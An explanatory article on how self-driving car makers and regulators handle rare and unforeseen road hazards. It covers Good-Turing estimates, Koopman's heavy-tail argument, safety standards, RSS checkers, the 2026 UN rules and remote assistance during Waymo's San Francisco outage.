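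Statisticians can also estimate the chance that a fleet's next observation will be of a type it has not yet encountered. They divide the number of types seen exactly once, n₁, by the total number of observations, N. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed the method during their wartime codebreaking, and Good published it in 1953.

This works because each observation can be compared with the rest of the record. If its type appears nowhere else, the observation would have been new to somebody who had only the others. Such observations make up a share n₁/N of the record.

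Suppose a company has logged a million objects in its cars' paths, and 400 of them are the only example of their type. The chance that the next object is of a new type is about 400/1,000,000, or 1 in 2,500. If 4,000 cars each log 50 objects a day, the fleet will meet about 80 new types of object every day, at least at first.

This estimate can be made without a list of the missing types, but it doesn't show what they are or how dangerous they would be. It also applies only if the next object comes from the same mix of roads and seasons as the record, so it would be too low for a fleet moving from Phoenix to a city with snow. Repeated sightings of the same object add little: if 30 cars pass the same sofa in one afternoon, that is closer to one observation than to 30.

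The estimate also depends on what counts as a type. Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* gives the example of a person with a hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, a car should stop, wait for the person to cross and then go, but if the person is a construction worker holding the pole, the car must stay until the worker turns the sign round. Neither scene would add a new type to a log that lists people, poles and stop signs separately. Listing combinations instead would produce far more types seen only once, and so a much higher estimated chance of meeting something new.

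### Koopman's heavy tail

If new types keep appearing, it matters whether fixing each one makes the car noticeably safer. Koopman (2018) compared two imaginary cars that each meet an unsafe surprise once every million miles. Engineers test each car for a billion miles and fix every surprise that turns up.

In a hypothetical example, two self-driving cars each meet a surprise about once every million miles, and each is tested for a billion miles. The first car faces 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once every 100 million miles. It meets each kind about 10 times during testing, so with luck the engineers fix them all. The second car faces 100,000 kinds, each occurring once every 100 billion miles. It also meets about 1,000 surprises during testing, but nearly all are of different kinds, so the engineers see only about 1% of the kinds. After they fix those, the car goes 1.01 million miles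 between surprises instead of 1 million.

Turing and Good's estimate can distinguish the two cases. The first car's log would contain almost no kinds of surprise that occurred only once. In the second car's log, about 990 of the 1,000 surprises would be of kinds that occurred only once, so about 99% of its future surprises would be of new kinds. A company could calculate this percentage from its own incident records, and it would be more informative than total mileage.

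Koopman uses the term "heavy tail" for a distribution in which very rare events together make up much of the risk. He now thinks companies will probably not solve this problem by training in the foreseeable future. He adds that retraining may fail even for a known problem, citing a school district's unsuccessful attempt to help Waymo's cars learn to stop for buses. He speculates that end-to-end learning makes unwanted behaviour harder to remove.

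Waymo says its cars drive millions of miles a week and regularly meet situations that are rare for any one person. It argues that their crash rates would not be so far below human rates if they could not handle many of these situations. The argument is persuasive about the total harm so far, since rare situations have not caused enough injuries to cancel Waymo's advantage on the streets where it operates. It is less persuasive about new cities, or about a rare event that could hurt many people at once.

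The arithmetic also assumes that each fix removes only one kind of surprise. A car that stops for any solid object in its lane can handle thousands of kinds that nobody has recorded. Koopman accepts in his own summary, *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), that generalising from recorded events to whole classes of unusual situations will help. How much the second car can improve therefore depends on how many of its 100,000 surprises have the same remedy. Many unfamiliar obstacles probably do, since the car only needs to know where they are to stop or steer around them, but closed lanes, hand signals and floodwater need other remedies.

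### Standards for hazards nobody has identified

Safety engineering for cars long focused on faults, such as a broken sensor or a programming error. ISO 21448, an international standard published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when everything works as designed but the design cannot handle the situation. The dust cloud that trapped Boss in 2007 would fall under it, because no sensor had failed.

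The standard sorts scenarios by whether engineers know about them and whether they are hazardous. For known hazardous scenarios, engineers change the design or restrict where the car drives, then test the result. To find unknown ones, they use methods such as varied simulation, random combinations of conditions and long drives on public roads. Engineers can never show that they have found them all, so the company has to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, often with statistics such as the rule of three.

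UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, calls for a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a vehicle is safe enough for a particular use. Koopman led its drafting. The standard lists many things engineers must consider, but they must also state their assumptions and check them once the cars are on the road.

A safety case might assume that the car detects any object taller than 20 centimetres at least 80 metres away. The company can count late detections, including those that did no harm. Many late detections of one kind of object would show that the assumption is wrong, possibly before anybody is hurt. This works even for an object that nobody listed, as long as the car eventually detects it and records the distance.

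Both standards require companies to plan for unknown hazards, which a fixed test cannot do. But in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Widen (2024) criticise the terminology of industry standards for focusing on specific, identified hazards and for keeping assumptions made for vehicles that people supervise.

### A simple check on a complicated planner

Engineers can also limit what a car does without predicting what its planner will propose. A complex planner, perhaps a learned one, proposes a path, and a much simpler program checks it against a few rules. If the path breaks a rule, the checker replaces it with a safe response such as braking. Engineers then need to prove only that the checker and the response are correct.

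The best-known set of rules is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of the company Mobileye proposed in 2017. Its rule for following another vehicle sets a minimum gap:

d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)² / (2b) − v_f² / (2B)

Here vᵣ is the speed of the car behind, v_f is the speed of the vehicle in front and ρ is the response time. In the worst case, the car behind accelerates at a until it responds, covering the distance in the first two terms. It then brakes at b, covering the distance in the third term. The vehicle in front brakes as hard as it can, at B, and the last term is its stopping distance. If the result is negative, the minimum gap is zero.

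Suppose both vehicles travel at 20 metres a second (about 45 miles an hour), with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2, b = 5 and B = 8 metres per second squared. The gap must be 10 + 0.25 + 44.1 − 25, or about 29 metres. If the car is instead approaching a sofa on the road, v_f and the last term are zero, so the car needs about 54 metres. The formula has no term for what the object is, so it applies equally to a sofa, a truck or something nobody has seen before.

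The checker's proof depends on the object's position and speed. If perception misses the sofa, the checker has nothing to measure and approves the path. If perception wrongly tracks the sofa as a vehicle moving at 20 metres a second, the checker accepts a gap of 29 metres when the car needs 54. The proof is still valid in these cases, but it relies on false information. The checker would not have prevented the error in Tempe, where Uber's software did not place the pedestrian in the car's path until too late.

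The result also depends on B, the hardest braking assumed for whatever is ahead. A mattress that falls from a truck and catches on the road may stop faster than any vehicle can brake. RSS guarantees only that a car following its rules will not cause a collision if others behave within its assumptions, so it does not cover hitting a person whom another car throws into the lane.

A checker based on distance will also approve a path into a closed but empty lane. Engineers can add a rule against entering closures, but the perception system then has to recognise the closure. Checkers are therefore much more useful for preventing collisions with objects the sensors have located than for avoiding dangers that depend on what an object means.

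### What regulators ask for

The newest international rules rely on safety cases more than on fixed tests. On 24 June 2026, a forum of the UN Economic Commission for Europe adopted the first global regulations for fully automated driving. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reports that manufacturers must have their safety management audited, show that their systems pose no unreasonable risk, record safety data and monitor the cars in use. The system must drive at least as well as a competent human driver.

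The forum adopted two texts. One is a global technical regulation, which binds manufacturers only after countries write it into their own law. The other is a UN Regulation on vehicle approval, which GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle rules, lists as number 185. According to UN News, the rules were expected to enter into force about a month after adoption, while The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gives January 2027. The two dates may refer to different texts.

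Drafts of both relied more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs. This approach suits unfamiliar objects because a published list of test objects, like Boss's playbook of driving scenarios, would contain only what somebody had thought of. But an auditor has to judge whether an argument is good, which is harder than measuring whether a car stopped before a dummy. The phrase "competent human driver" is also open to dispute when competent drivers would disagree about whether to straddle a piece of debris.

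The United States helped write the global regulation but regulates differently at home. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, and NHTSA acts mainly afterwards, through crash reports, investigations and recalls. States can add permits and restrictions, as California did when it barred Waymo from its freeways in November 2026. Since June 2025, federal rules have excluded many of the most minor incidents from crash reporting. Teoh and colleagues want companies to also report mileage by month and location, which would let researchers calculate crash rates for every fleet.

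China, which also helped to draft the global regulation, is preparing mandatory national standards. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) says they will set more detailed requirements for Level 3 systems, which need a person ready to take over, and Level 4 systems, which need nobody within their operating conditions. By late June, the standard had been drafted and was going through approval, according to 王 (2026), in *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet*. It includes standardised test scenarios, which make manufacturers easier to compare but can test unforeseen objects only if regulators vary the scenarios or keep some secret.

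### Asking a person

When a car cannot interpret a scene, it can stop and contact a remote assistant. People are good at cases that a distance check cannot resolve, such as telling whether an officer is waving traffic through or whether a line of cones closes a lane. Koopman argues that robotaxis currently need this help except in very restricted conditions, and that the assistants are therefore an essential part of the safety system.

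The car must first recognise that it needs help from a remote assistant. If its model labels an armchair as road with 98% probability, the car will not request help. The assistant then needs to understand the scene, which may mean reviewing what happened before the request, and needs enough control over the car to act. Assistants can also make mistakes, and if one wrongly tells an uncertain car that a light is green, the car has no good way to detect the error.

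Koopman estimates that it can take a remote helper tens of seconds to understand a complicated scene. At 30 miles an hour, a car covers about 270 metres in 20 seconds, so it must stop or find a safe path without help. A remote helper can therefore decide how a stationary car should get past a strange object, but can't respond quickly enough to keep a moving car from hitting one.

Remote assistance also depends on cars requesting help at different times. On 20 December 2025, a power cut disabled traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from a person. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requests came close together that a backlog formed, and the delayed cars added to the congestion. Axios' *Power outage shows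 the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also knocked out cellular networks, which the cars need to reach an assistant.

A queue can grow quickly when many cars ask for help at once. For example, ten assistants who each take 30 seconds per request can handle 1,200 an hour, which may be enough on a normal day. If 600 cars ask within ten minutes, the assistants can answer only 200 in that time and need another 20 minutes for the rest. The waiting cars may also block one another. Stanford CIS, a law school research centre, points out that staff may then have to free the cars in a particular order, which is difficult if they treat each car as a separate case.

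Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the failure appeared to be in how Waymo managed the service, not in the cars' software, and that Waymo should have suspended rides earlier. Waymo eventually told its cars to pull over and returned them to depots in waves. It also planned an update to let them cross dark junctions "more decisively", Smart Cities Dive (2025) reports. The update should reduce requests for human checks, but the cars will have to make more of these decisions on their own.

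That trade is reasonable for dark traffic lights, which engineers can now test thoroughly. It helps less in an earthquake, when many cars could meet cracked roads, fallen wires and improvised diversions within the same few minutes. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman argues that regulators should require companies to prove they can handle an earthquake. A company could begin by rehearsing a large surge of requests with some of its staff and communications unavailable.
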